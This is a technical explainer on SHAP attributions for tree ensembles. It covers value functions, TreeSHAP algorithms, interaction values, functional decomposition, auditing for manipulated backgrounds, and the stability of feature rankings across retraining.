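For a given background row, each payoff is the model's output for a mixed row, which takes the known features from the explained row and the rest from the background row. A mixed row reaches a leaf only if its value at every split on the path leads toward that leaf. If only one of the two original rows has such a value at a split, the mixed row must take that feature from that row. If both do, either source works at that split, and if neither does, no mixed row can reach the leaf. The leaf is also unreachable if two splits on the same feature require different sources.

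For every other leaf, just one choice of sources for the features that matter leads there, so the sum over subsets reduces to a single term. Let $a$ features have to come from the explained row and $b$ from the background row, and let $c$ be the leaf's value. Then each of the $a$ features gets

$$c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}$$

and each of the $b$ features gets

$$-c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

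In Model A, only the leaf worth 80 matters. A patient with both symptoms gets these attributions against each type of background patient in the hospital.

| Background patient | Share | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| Fever only | 10% | 0 | 80 |
| Cough only | 10% | 80 | 0 |
| Both symptoms | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 24 | 24 |

The algorithm skips leaves that no mixed row can reach. When both rows take the same branch, it follows that branch. If they take different branches at a feature not yet used on the path, it explores both and records which row supplies the feature on each. If the feature has already been used, it takes the branch of the row already supplying that feature.

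This takes at most one pass through each tree for each pair of rows. For the mortality model's 6,765 trees, explaining 1,000 people against 100 background rows takes up to about 677 million passes. The attributions for each pair add up to the difference between the two predictions, so they can explain why the model gives one person a higher risk than another.

If a category such as blood type is stored as one yes-or-no column per type, and each column counts as a separate feature, mixing rows can produce a patient with two blood types or none. Laberge and Pequignot extend the algorithm to treat such columns as one feature, which the SHAP library could not do at the time.

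### How large should the background be?

A background dataset is usually a sample, so interventional values contain sampling error. According to Filom and colleagues, the expected squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of background rows, so halving the typical error takes four times as many rows and four times as much computation.

In the 96-dataset comparison, 50 background rows gave differences above 30% in 18 datasets, and 100 rows gave them in 9. Liu and colleagues suggest computing the results with 100 rows, repeating with 200, and using a larger sample if they differ noticeably. This checks only whether the sample is large enough. If the rows come from the wrong population, the results may agree at both sizes and still be misleading.

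Newer algorithms make large backgrounds practical. FastPD, which Liu and colleagues introduce in the same paper, first sends all the background rows through each tree. For each leaf and each set of features on its path, it records how many rows would reach the leaf if the tree ignored the splits on those features. It then looks up these counts for every row to explain, so its running time, like WOODELF's, depends on the number of background rows plus the number of rows to explain, rather than their product. With 8,000 of each and 20 trees of depth 5, FastPD took 1.26 seconds, compared with 295 seconds for the SHAP library's interventional algorithm. The number of counts multiplies as trees use more features, so FastPD suits the shallow trees of boosted models better than forests of deep trees.

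CatBoost models allow another shortcut. Their trees are oblivious, meaning every node at the same level uses the same feature and threshold. The leaves therefore form a complete grid, and the number of training rows in each leaf is enough to calculate the interventional averages. Filom and colleagues use these counts to precompute a table of attributions for every leaf, based on the whole training set. Explaining a row then requires looking up only one leaf per tree. XGBoost and LightGBM trees don't generally form complete grids, so their leaf counts aren't enough to calculate all the averages.

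### What the SHAP library does by default

For tree models, the SHAP library's default setting, "auto", computes interventional values if the user supplies a background dataset and path-dependent values otherwise. Two analysts who explain the same model in SHAP may therefore use different value functions without noticing. "Auto" replaced the previous default, "interventional", in version 0.47, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025. SHAP does not offer conditional values for tree models.

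The attributions built into XGBoost and LightGBM are path-dependent. shapiq, a Python library for Shapley values and interactions, also uses path-dependent values by default.

SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows, but the masker, the component that stores them, keeps at most 100 by default and samples from any larger set. In 2024 a user reported that the explainer for tree models always cut the background to 100 rows, even after the user raised the masker's limit, as suggested. The report is in the discussion of a proposed code change, *improve transparency concerning background samples* (CloseChoice, 2024). CloseChoice, who helps maintain the library, replied that no sampling should occur. Version 0.52, released in May 2026, logs a message when it samples the background, but at a level that Python normally hides. Users can check how many rows the explainer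 kept in its "data" attribute.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Suppose fever and cough always occur together, and half the patients have both. One model gives 80 points for a fever and ignores coughs, and another gives 80 points for a cough and ignores fevers. The models agree on every patient. A patient with both symptoms scores 40 points above the base value. Interventional values assign all 40 points to the symptom the model uses, so the two models get opposite explanations. Conditional values give each symptom 20 points in both models, because knowing either symptom is enough to determine the score.

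*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) summarises the dispute over which answer is right. Janzing and colleagues prefer interventional values. Both they and Sundararajan and Najmi point out that conditional values can credit features the model does not use. To rule this out, Sundararajan and Najmi propose an axiom called Dummy, which requires a feature's attribution to be zero if changing the feature never changes the model's output. The missingness property in the uniqueness theorem is weaker because it refers to payoffs, and learning about a cough can change the conditional payoff of a model that uses only fever.

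Frye and colleagues object that interventional values depend on the model's output for impossible rows, as permutation importance does when it shuffles a feature. In the example, the two explanations differ only because the models treat a fever without a cough differently, and no such patient exists. Aas and colleagues also use conditional values, drawing the unknown features from an estimate of their distribution given the known ones. Path-dependent values don't avoid implausible rows either. When a patient in the earlier hospital is known to have a cough, path-dependent values give the branch without fever half the weight, although only a fifth of coughing patients have no fever.

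Chen and colleagues argue that the two methods are useful for different purposes. They illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data from 25,535 people. The model does not use body mass index (BMI), so BMI's interventional attribution is zero. Its conditional attribution is substantial because BMI is correlated with the features the model does use, and adding BMI to the list of features to explain reduces their conditional attributions.

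Conditional attribution can help when someone suspects that a model uses a stand-in for a feature it officially excludes, such as ethnicity. An attribution to the excluded feature shows that the feature carries information about the model's output, but not that the model was designed to use that information. Chen and colleagues note that simpler correlation checks can also find stand-ins.

#### Loans and genes

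In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues considered people who want to know how to improve their chances of getting a loan. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending platform LendingClub to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by interventional SHAP values and, separately, by conditional SHAP values. They then set up to ten features, in ranked order, to their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

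That outcome was certain in advance. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the interventional SHAP value is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

which is exactly how much the output falls when feature $i$ is set to its average. No ranking could do better on this test. The experiment does show why conditional values make poor advice about a model's score: they may tell an applicant to change something the model ignores. But neither method shows whether a change would make the applicant more likely to repay the loan.

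The second experiment is about finding causes. Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 genes, randomly chosen from 1,000, and adding noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by average absolute SHAP value. At each position, the ranking by conditional values had included more of the 40 genes than the ranking by interventional values.

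The Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and it may drop the gene that affects the outcome. Interventional values are then zero for that gene, while conditional values give it part of the credit. But conditional values also give credit to correlated genes that have no effect, so they are useful for choosing candidates for laboratory tests, not for identifying causes.

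Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis with an elastic net, a linear regression that tends to spread its coefficients over correlated features. Its interventional values reflected the correlations among the genes better than the Lasso's did. A researcher who wants correlated features to share credit can therefore choose a model that spreads credit among them, without having to estimate conditional distributions.

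Both experiments used linear models, for which conditional values are much easier to compute. The average output of a linear model is its output for the average row, so Chen and colleagues only needed the expected values of the unknown features, which they calculated by assuming a normal distribution. This shortcut fails for trees. If a tree outputs 80 above a threshold and 0 below it, its average output depends on how often the feature is above the threshold, which can't be determined from the feature's expected value alone. The experiments support the distinction between purposes, but they don't show how well estimates of conditional values would work for boosted trees.

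Interventional values are the better default for explaining or auditing a decision because they describe the model that made it. Conditional values suit questions about what the features reveal, if the conditional distributions can be estimated well. The main argument for path-dependent values is that they need no background dataset and take little time to compute.

### Why conditional values are hard to compute

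The other two value functions let TreeSHAP work on each tree separately and ignore features the tree doesn't use. Filom and colleagues show that this fails for conditional values. A feature absent from a tree can still affect the tree's conditional payoff if it is correlated with a feature the tree uses. With 79 correlated features, computing conditional values for a tree that uses four of them may therefore still involve all 79.

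Conditional values can also vary between rows in the same box of the tree's grid. A tree may treat blood pressures of 131 and 139 identically, but the two pressures are associated with slightly different ages, so the expected output differs. Interventional and path-dependent values are constant within each box, so an algorithm can compute them from a limited set of leaves and counts.

When features are continuous, there may be no other row with exactly the same known values, so an analyst can't rely on averaging over matching rows. Some methods include similar rows in the average. Others fit a model of the features' joint distribution, but errors in that model cause errors in the attributions.

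Van den Broeck and colleagues proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2021) that if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is about as hard as computing the model's average output, which is easy for trees. They also proved that with dependent features, the problem can be #P-hard even for trivial models and a simple distribution, so an efficient exact algorithm for all cases is very unlikely to exist. These worst-case results don't rule out good approximations for particular datasets.

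### When the leaf values are uncertain

Even with a fixed value function, a SHAP value inherits the uncertainty of the leaf values it is based on. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, measure this by asking how much the attributions could change if a few more training rows arrived with unknown outcomes. If a leaf has $N$ rows, of which $n$ belong to the predicted class, then $m$ extra rows could move its value anywhere in the interval

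$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\ \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right]$$

Adding one row to a leaf with 10 positive cases out of 30 changes the leaf's value from 0.333 to between 0.323 and 0.355. In a leaf with thousands of rows, it would make almost no difference.

The user chooses the total number of extra rows, and the method finds the lowest and highest SHAP value each feature could have across all placements of those rows. This is feasible because, when the tree's splits and the value function are fixed, a SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf values. The algorithm assigns one row at a time to the leaf where it changes the attribution most, which gives the exact limits for a single tree. A less conservative version averages over random placements of the extra rows.

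Zhu and colleagues tried this on a decision tree of depth 6 that predicts diabetes, allowing two extra rows. For one patient whom the tree classed as non-diabetic, blood glucose had an attribution of −0.137 and BMI had −0.130. The intervals for their sizes, 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose and 0.122 to 0.135 for BMI, overlap, so the method can't certify which feature mattered more. Both clearly mattered more than age, whose interval was 0.053 to 0.073. For a patient classed as diabetic, glucose mattered far more than any other feature, with an interval of 0.334 to 0.365.

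Such intervals can keep readers from overinterpreting small differences in a bar chart. The exact calculation could take too long for a large ensemble, so Zhu and colleagues use a faster method whose worst-case intervals may be wider than necessary. The intervals don't account for uncertainty about which splits the training algorithm would choose or which value function is appropriate. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, enough training data would make the intervals arbitrarily narrow, but the two trees' path-dependent attributions would still differ.

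### Distorted attributions and how to check for them

A model's owner may want a sensitive feature to appear unimportant. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is well documented that deliberate manipulation can change attributions drastically while barely affecting predictions. Interventional values are vulnerable to manipulation through the background dataset and the mixed rows.

In the hospital where symptoms tend to occur together, a patient with both had an interventional attribution of 24 for Fever. If the background contains only patients with a fever, replacing her fever with theirs changes nothing, so her attribution for Fever drops to 0. Cough gets 16, and the base value rises from 32 to 64. The calculation is correct for this background, but a reader who assumes the background represents all patients will conclude that the fever didn't matter. The same can happen by accident, for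 example if a bank uses only approved applicants as its background and they vary little in the feature that led to a rejection.

An auditor can guard against this by independently drawing the background from the population the explanation is supposed to refer to. If that isn't possible, the auditor can ask for the background rows and compare each feature's distribution with the population's. Comparing the base value with the model's average output over the population is quicker and would reveal the problem in the hospital example, but it isn't enough by itself because someone could select a biased sample with the same average output. Repeating the analysis with several independent samples shows how much the attributions depend on the particular rows.

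Mixed rows are harder to check because a model can behave differently on real rows and on combinations of features that never occur in practice. Its behaviour on those combinations affects no actual decision, but it affects the interventional averages and can hide or exaggerate a feature's role. This can happen even if nobody designed the model to mislead, since the training data contain no such combinations for it to learn from.

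An auditor can avoid relying on mixed rows by testing the model on real ones. They can find pairs of real people who are similar except for the sensitive feature and compare their predictions, or compare predictions across groups after accounting for legitimate differences. If the feature clearly matters in these tests but has attributions near zero, the mixed rows need closer inspection. The auditor can also recompute the attributions using only background rows that resemble the person being explained, which makes the mixed rows more realistic. A large change in the attributions is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove manipulation, because correlation between features can also cause it.

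These checks are useful only if the auditor has the model that makes the decisions. Running a sample of logged cases through the supplied model and comparing the outputs with the recorded ones can reveal that a different model was supplied.

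## How are interactions and overall patterns read from many explanations?

A SHAP value combines a feature's own contribution with its share of the contributions it makes jointly with other features. Attributions of 30 for Fever and 30 for Cough could therefore come from Model A or from a model whose symptoms don't interact. Telling such models apart requires either a finer breakdown of the prediction or a comparison of many predictions.

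### Separating pairs from single features

Two features interact when learning both changes the output by more or less than the sum of what each would change alone. Let $\Delta_i(S)$ be the change in output when feature $i$ joins the known features in $S$. The interaction between features $i$ and $j$ is then

$$I_{ij}(S) = \Delta_i(S\cup\{j\}) - \Delta_i(S)$$

For the patient with both symptoms in Model A, learning of the fever adds 40 points if the cough is known and 20 if it isn't, so the interaction is 20. In larger models the result depends on which other features are known, so Lundberg and colleagues average it with weights similar to Shapley's:

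$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{S} w_{|S|}\,I_{ij}(S), \qquad w_s = \frac{s!\,(M-2-s)!}{(M-1)!}$$

This is the SHAP interaction value. The sum covers every set $S$ that contains neither feature, and the factor ½ gives each feature half of the interaction. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus its half of each of its interactions.

| | Fever in A | Cough in A | Fever in B | Cough in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
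| Main effect | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Half of the interaction | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SHAP value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

The extra 10 points that Model B gives for a cough don't depend on fever, so they leave the interaction unchanged and raise only Cough's main effect.

The breakdown also shows why the same symptom can get different attributions in different patients. In Model A, a fever has a SHAP value of 30 if the patient also has a cough and 10 if she doesn't. The fever's main effect is 20 in both cases, but its half of the interaction is +10 with a cough and −10 without one.

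An interaction value also equals half the difference between a feature's SHAP value when the other feature is always known and when it is never known. Lundberg and colleagues therefore run TreeSHAP twice for every feature, or 158 times for the mortality model. The quadrature method of Wettenstein and colleagues computed pairwise interactions 4 to 58 times as fast on ordinary processors.

### Combinations of three or more

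Pairwise interaction values can't fully describe a model in which three features interact. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) presents TreeSHAP-IQ, which computes path-dependent interaction values for combinations of any size. It extends the polynomials of Linear TreeShap and passes through each tree once per explained row. The user chooses a maximum size, and an adjustment from *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) makes the scores up to that size add up to the prediction minus the base value.

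The choice of maximum size affects the scores, as shown by the tree that gives 80 points for fever, cough and headache together and 0 otherwise. The patient with all three symptoms is 70 points above the base value of 10.

| Maximum size | Each symptom | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | | |
| 2 | 8.3 | 15 | |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A maximum of one gives ordinary SHAP values, and a maximum of two gives SHAP interaction values, with the two halves of each pair added together. The second row has no separate term for the three-way effect, so this effect makes the pairs look stronger and the single symptoms weaker than in the third row. A main effect calculated from pairs alone can therefore still include part of a larger interaction.

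Muschalik and colleagues applied the method to several standard datasets. In a house-price model, latitude had a positive SHAP value for one home in San Francisco, but most of that value came from its interaction with longitude, so the home's exact location mattered rather than how far north it was. In a model of bicycle rentals, the prediction for 7 p.m. on a non-working day was 316, compared with a base value of 191. The hour alone added 112 rentals, but its interaction with the non-working day subtracted 60.

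The number of possible scores grows quickly with the size of the groups considered. German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, has only 20 features, but explaining one applicant with groups of up to seven features can produce as many as 137,979 scores. The mortality model's features form 79,079 triples and about 1.5 million groups of four. Most of the larger groups have a score of zero because, according to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), features can interact in a tree only if they share a path from the top to a leaf. In trees of depth 4, no group of five can interact, and each leaf allows at most one group of four. But the mortality model has up to 108,240 leaves, which still leaves far too many nonzero scores to read.

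For one German Credit applicant, Muschalik and colleagues found that interactions became weak at size five and almost disappeared at sizes six and seven. A user could stop at the size where interactions become weak, though stopping at five still leaves up to 21,699 scores. The researchers did not test whether the additional scores improve understanding, and they call for user studies.

### Writing the model as a sum of effects

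If the maximum size equals the number of features, the scores become a functional decomposition, which writes the whole model as a sum of main effects and interactions:

$$f(x) = m_0 + \sum_k m_k(x_k) + \sum_{j<k} m_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \dots$$

Each term depends only on the features named in it, so two people of the same age have the same main effect for age, even if their SHAP values for age differ. A curve can show a main effect and a surface can show a pairwise term, and these plots apply to every row.

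Many sets of terms add up to the same model, so the decomposition needs a rule to select one. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, choose the terms so that those for any set of features and its subsets add up to the interventional payoff of that set. They prove that the interventional SHAP value is then

$$\phi_k(x) = m_k + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j m_{kj} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i<j} m_{kij} + \dots$$

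In the three-symptom tree, every term is 10 for the patient with all three symptoms, so each symptom gets 10 + ½(10 + 10) + ⅓ × 10 = 23.3. The formula lets us interpret SHAP values without game theory, because it divides every interaction equally among the features involved.

It also shows how a SHAP value can mislead. Hiabu and colleagues consider the model $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.3. For a row with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the main effect of $x_1$ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4. These cancel to give a SHAP value of 0, so $x_1$ appears to have played no part in the prediction. A partial dependence plot, an older tool that shows the average output at each value of a feature, leaves out interactions and shows only the base value plus the main effect.

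In an XGBoost model of bicycle rentals, the decomposition separated patterns that SHAP values had combined. The main effect of the hour peaked at commuting times. The working-day feature had no main effect but interacted strongly with the hour, since working days had more rentals in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. Three-way terms showed that hour and temperature interacted more strongly on non-working days.

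Hiabu and colleagues also used the decomposition to remove a feature from a trained model. In their simulation, salaries rose by one unit per weekly working hour, and men received 20 extra units. Men worked 40 hours on average and women worked 30. XGBoost predicted a median gap of 29.8 units between men and women. Retraining without the sex column left the gap unchanged, because working hours were a close proxy for sex. Dropping every term that involved sex from the original model reduced the gap to 10.6, close to the 10 units due to hours. On census data, retraining reduced the gap in predictions from 0.13 to 0.07, and dropping the terms reduced it to 0.05. Dropping the terms removes discrimination only if the assumed causes are right, and in particular if the difference in hours is itself acceptable.

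The value function affects interactions as well as single attributions. Liu and colleagues examined the interaction between age and family relationship in a census model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. With interventional averages over the full background, the interaction had a small positive effect for husbands of prime working age and an effect near or slightly below zero for wives. With path-dependent weighting, it was zero for both, which would imply that age affected husbands' and wives' predictions in the same way.

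Liu and colleagues suggest keeping only main effects and pairwise interactions when terms involving three or more features contribute little, and reporting how far, on average, this shortened sum is from the model's predictions. Models restricted to main effects and pairwise interactions from the start don't have this discrepancy.

### From attributions to a ranking

The usual way to turn SHAP values into feature importances is to average their absolute values over a dataset. In Model A, this mean absolute SHAP value is 20 for both symptoms. In Model B, it is 20 for Fever and 25 for Cough, so it ranks the symptoms correctly, unlike gain.

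Averaging can hide effects that are large but rare. Suppose an abnormal blood result affects 1% of people and adds 2 to the logarithm of their death rate, multiplying the rate by 7.4. The blood test's mean absolute SHAP value is only 0.04. A feature that adds 0.1 for half the population and subtracts 0.1 for the other half has a mean absolute value of 0.1, although the death rates of the two halves differ by only 22%. SHAP's *beeswarm plot* orders features by mean absolute value by default, according to its documentation. Users can sort by the largest absolute value instead to find features that matter greatly to a few people, but a single unusual row can then decide a feature's rank.

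Main effects and interactions can also cancel each other before the averaging. Hiabu and colleagues propose taking the absolute value of each term first, or reporting the terms separately. When they trained XGBoost on the function $x_1 + x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_2x_3x_4$, $x_1$ and $x_3$ had equal importance by mean absolute SHAP. The separate scores showed that $x_1$ had only a main effect, while $x_3$ also had interactions.

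A model can depend on a feature whose score is zero, which matters because analysts often discard features with low scores. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model whose output depends on a feature even though the feature's interventional SHAP value is zero for every row that could really occur. A smaller example shows how this can happen. In the population below, all old people are retired and nobody else is, and the background dataset is the whole population.

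| Age group | Retired | Share of rows | Output | SHAP value of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | No | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle-aged | No | 1/3 | 20 | 0 |
| Old | Yes | 1/3 | 50 | 0 |
| Young | Yes | None | 100 | 30 |
| Middle-aged | Yes | None | 0 | −30 |
| Old | No | None | 10 | 0 |

The model gives middle-aged workers 20 points more than young workers, so it uses age. But interventional values also depend on the model's outputs for young and middle-aged retirees, who don't exist, and those outputs exactly offset the 20-point difference.

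Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the analyst shuffles every column separately and averages the absolute SHAP values over the shuffled rows. Age then scores 6.7 instead of 0. A low score justifies removing the feature, but a high one may reflect only the model's behaviour on impossible rows created by the shuffling. Both counterexamples are artificial, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in trained ensembles.

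### Plotting many explanations

A summary plot, called a beeswarm plot in SHAP, shows the individual attributions behind each average. Each feature has its own row, with a dot for every person. The dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low. Dots pile up where many people have similar attributions.

Lundberg and colleagues first drew one of these plots for a mortality model with 14 features and 9,932 people. Age mattered most, and predicted risk rose smoothly with it. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, had a large effect only for the minority of people with high values. Many measurements had a long tail of dots only on the higher-risk side, so extreme values could raise the predicted risk a lot but not lower it much.

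The mortality model with 79 features showed the same pattern. Lundberg and colleagues point out that a feature with low overall importance can therefore be extremely important for particular people. A bar chart of mean absolute values would not reveal these rare, large risks. The summary plot, however, doesn't connect one person's dots across the lines, so it can't show which features act together.

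A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If the model has no interactions and the plot uses interventional SHAP values, the dots for everyone with the same feature value are at the same height. In Model A, patients with a fever appear at two heights, 30 and 10, depending on whether they have a cough. Those without a fever appear at −10 and −30. This vertical spread suggests an interaction but doesn't show which other feature is involved, so analysts colour the dots by a second feature and look for a pattern.

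In the smaller mortality model, colouring the blood-pressure plot by age showed that high blood pressure raised predicted risk more for younger people. SHAP interaction values confirmed the pattern. A plot of blood pressure's main effect had very little vertical spread, and the interaction with age accounted for most of the spread in the original plot.

With path-dependent values, vertical spread can appear even without an interaction. Suppose a tree adds 30 points for each symptom, splits on Fever first and was trained on data from the hospital where 80% of patients with one symptom also have the other. A cough then has a path-dependent attribution of 10.5 in patients with a fever and 19.5 in those without, although it adds 30 points in both cases. Its interventional value is 15 in both groups. An apparent interaction is therefore worth checking with interventional values before reporting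 it.

None of these plots shows what causes death. The model learned that high blood pressure goes with a larger increase in risk among younger people in this survey. That could be because it does more harm to them, or because people who reach old age with high blood pressure are unusually resilient. The plots can't show which explanation is right or what treatment would achieve.

Analysts can also use attributions to group people. Grouping by the original features requires deciding how many dollars of income count as much as a year of age, whereas SHAP values are all in the units of the model's output. Lundberg and colleagues clustered 2,000 people from census data by their SHAP values and found groups whose members had high or low predicted incomes for similar reasons. These clusters accounted for more of the variation in predictions than clusters based on Saabas values.

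### Tracing errors to features

The same method can divide a model's error among its features. Lundberg and colleagues replace the output $f(x)$ with the loss $l(y, f(x))$ and compute interventional SHAP values for it. Features with negative values made the prediction for that row more accurate, and those with positive values made it less accurate. Averaging these values over successive groups of rows shows whether a feature still helps the model after deployment.

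One test of loss attribution used about 147,000 hospital procedures and a model that predicts how long a procedure will take. The model was trained on early procedures, and its use was simulated on later ones. Partway through, the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 were deliberately swapped to imitate a software fault. The model's overall error showed no sign of the swap, because most procedures took place in other rooms and durations vary widely. The loss attributed to the room 6 feature rose clearly when the swap began.

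The charts also exposed two problems that Lundberg and colleagues had not introduced deliberately. A temporary spike in the loss attributed to general anaesthesia led them to a period of corrupted hospital records. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, helped the model at first but gradually began to make its predictions worse, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the related procedures took. The journal version of the paper, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), presents these charts as a tool for monitoring models in use.

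This monitoring requires the true outcomes, which are known within hours for a procedure but could take years for a mortality model. With one chart per feature, some charts will show apparent changes by chance, so staff need to check the underlying records before acting on a change. The charts also don't show what delays procedures. For example, Room 6 may help predict long operations only because the hospital schedules them there.

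## Do attributions survive correlated features and retraining?

Each attribution describes one trained model, and organisations retrain their models when new data arrive or settings change. If two features carry nearly the same information, retraining can reverse their order in a ranking while the predictions barely change. The top feature in one month's chart may then rank much lower the next month, even though the patients or loan applicants have not changed.

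### How near-duplicates trade places

Suppose a hospital measures each patient's blood pressure in the morning and evening. Half the patients are above 140 on each reading, and for 98% of patients the two readings fall on the same side of 140. One tree adds 10 points of risk if the morning reading is above 140, and another does the same with the evening reading, so they agree on 98% of patients. For a patient with two high readings, the first tree's interventional SHAP values are +5 for the morning and 0 for the evening, and the second tree's are the reverse. Training picks the reading with the larger gain, and because the two columns are so similar, a handful of different patients in the training data can change which reading that is.

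Boosting makes this choice again in every tree. A split on the morning reading removes part of the pattern from the residuals, so the next tree's choice depends on which feature the first tree used. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this sequence favours whichever feature happened to be chosen first, and that its lead grows over thousands of trees.

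The algebra gives this idea little support. Take two features $A$ and $B$ with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and an outcome equal to their average plus noise. To keep the calculation simple, let each boosting step fit a linear regression on one feature instead of a tree. If the first step uses $A$, with learning rate $\eta$, the residual $r$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,A) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}(1-\eta), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r,B) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}(1-\eta\rho)$$

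At a correlation of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, these are 0.855 and 0.865. $B$ now has the slightly higher value, so the second step picks $B$. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that linear boosting alternates in this way when the features are interchangeable. $A$ keeps its lead in their worked example, but there the outcome depends only on $A$, and the first step leaves $A$'s relative advantage unchanged.

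They suggest that real trees break the alternation because threshold splits don't behave like regressions, a split at the top of a tree affects which features are useful below it, and random column sampling can give one feature an early lead by chance. The evidence that a lead then grows is experimental. In a simulated group of five equally useful features, the top feature's share of the group's importance rose steadily as Caraker and colleagues added trees to a single model. When they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the attributions, the share stayed flat.

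Boosting that uses every row and every feature for each tree is deterministic, so retraining with a new random seed produces the same model. An unchanged feature ranking after such a rerun is not evidence of stability. To test stability, an analyst has to sample rows or columns at random, vary the settings, or change the data.

### What averaging did in the experiments

The main simulation had 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five. Features in the same group were correlated, and the outcome was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise. Caraker and colleagues ran each method 50 times on fresh data and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. They defined stability as the average Spearman correlation between rankings over all pairs of runs. It is 1 if the order never changes and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

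The comparison covered four main approaches. The first, the usual workflow, trains 30 models with different settings and explains the best one. The second explains one very large model of about 15,000 trees. The third trains 30 models that differ only in their random seeds and averages their SHAP values. The fourth, DASH, trains 200 models with random settings and restricts each tree to 10 to 50% of the features. It then discards the less accurate models, selects a varied subset of the rest (usually about 12) and averages their SHAP values.

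| Approach | Simulated, correlation 0 | Simulated, correlation 0.9 | Breast Cancer | Superconductor | California Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large model | 0.955 | 0.938 | – | 0.721 | – |
| Single best model | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.376 | 0.840 | 0.969 |
| Average over seeds | 0.975 | 0.977 | 0.862 | 0.924 | 0.977 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.978 |

The differences in the simulation look tiny, partly because the score barely changes when features swap places within a group. If the ten groups always kept their order but the five features in each were shuffled at random, the expected stability would still be 0.990. The overlap between runs in the top five features separates the methods more clearly. At a correlation of 0.9, it was about 0.55 for the single best model, 0.86 for DASH and 0.92 for the average over seeds.

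The two averaging methods were equally stable in this simulation even though their procedures differ, which suggests that the stability comes from averaging over independently trained models. The poor result for the very large model is weaker evidence about the order of splits, because that model also predicted worse than the single best model, with a typical error of 0.733 against 0.613, and was already less stable when the features were uncorrelated.

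Averaging helped most on the Breast Cancer data, which describe cell nuclei by 30 measurements. Radius, perimeter and area are almost interchangeable, and 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9. When models were retrained on the same data, the single best model's stability was 0.376 and DASH's was 0.925. Choosing the best of 200 candidates instead of 30 did not help (0.339). On California Housing, which has eight features and milder correlations, the gain was only 0.009 and not statistically significant. In a simulation with curved effects and interactions, DASH and the single best model were about equally stable at correlations of 0 and 0.5, but at 0.9 DASH scored 0.887 and the single best model 0.811.

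Averaging over models can't remove the uncertainty from a limited sample. Caraker and colleagues crossed seven datasets with seven model seeds and measured how much of the variation in feature importance came from each. DASH cut the variation due to the choice of model by 86%, but the variation due to the data by only 31%. A ranking can therefore be very stable across retrainings on one dataset and still change when the dataset changes.

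The study also reports higher "accuracy" for averaging, 0.988 against 0.978 at a correlation of 0.9. Accuracy here means agreement with a division the researchers chose in advance, which gives all five features in a group equal credit. Averaging tends to produce equal shares, so it scores well almost by design. A further simulation tested a case where equal shares would be wrong, because only one of two correlated features affected the outcome. At a correlation of 0.9, the irrelevant feature got 6.8% of the credit from the single best model and 8.9% from DASH. At 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%.

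### Equally good models, different importances

The set of models that predict a dataset about equally well is called the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon\}$$

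where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under study, $L$ is the loss, $f_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model and $\epsilon$ is the extra loss the analyst will tolerate. Instead of one importance score per feature, they report the lowest and highest score that any model in the set gives it. They call this range model class reliance.

The range can be very wide. Suppose $A$ and $B$ now have a correlation of 0.99, the outcome is again their average plus noise, and each model predicts with a weighted average of the two.

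| Weight on A | Weight on B | Extra squared error | Permutation importance of A | Permutation importance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
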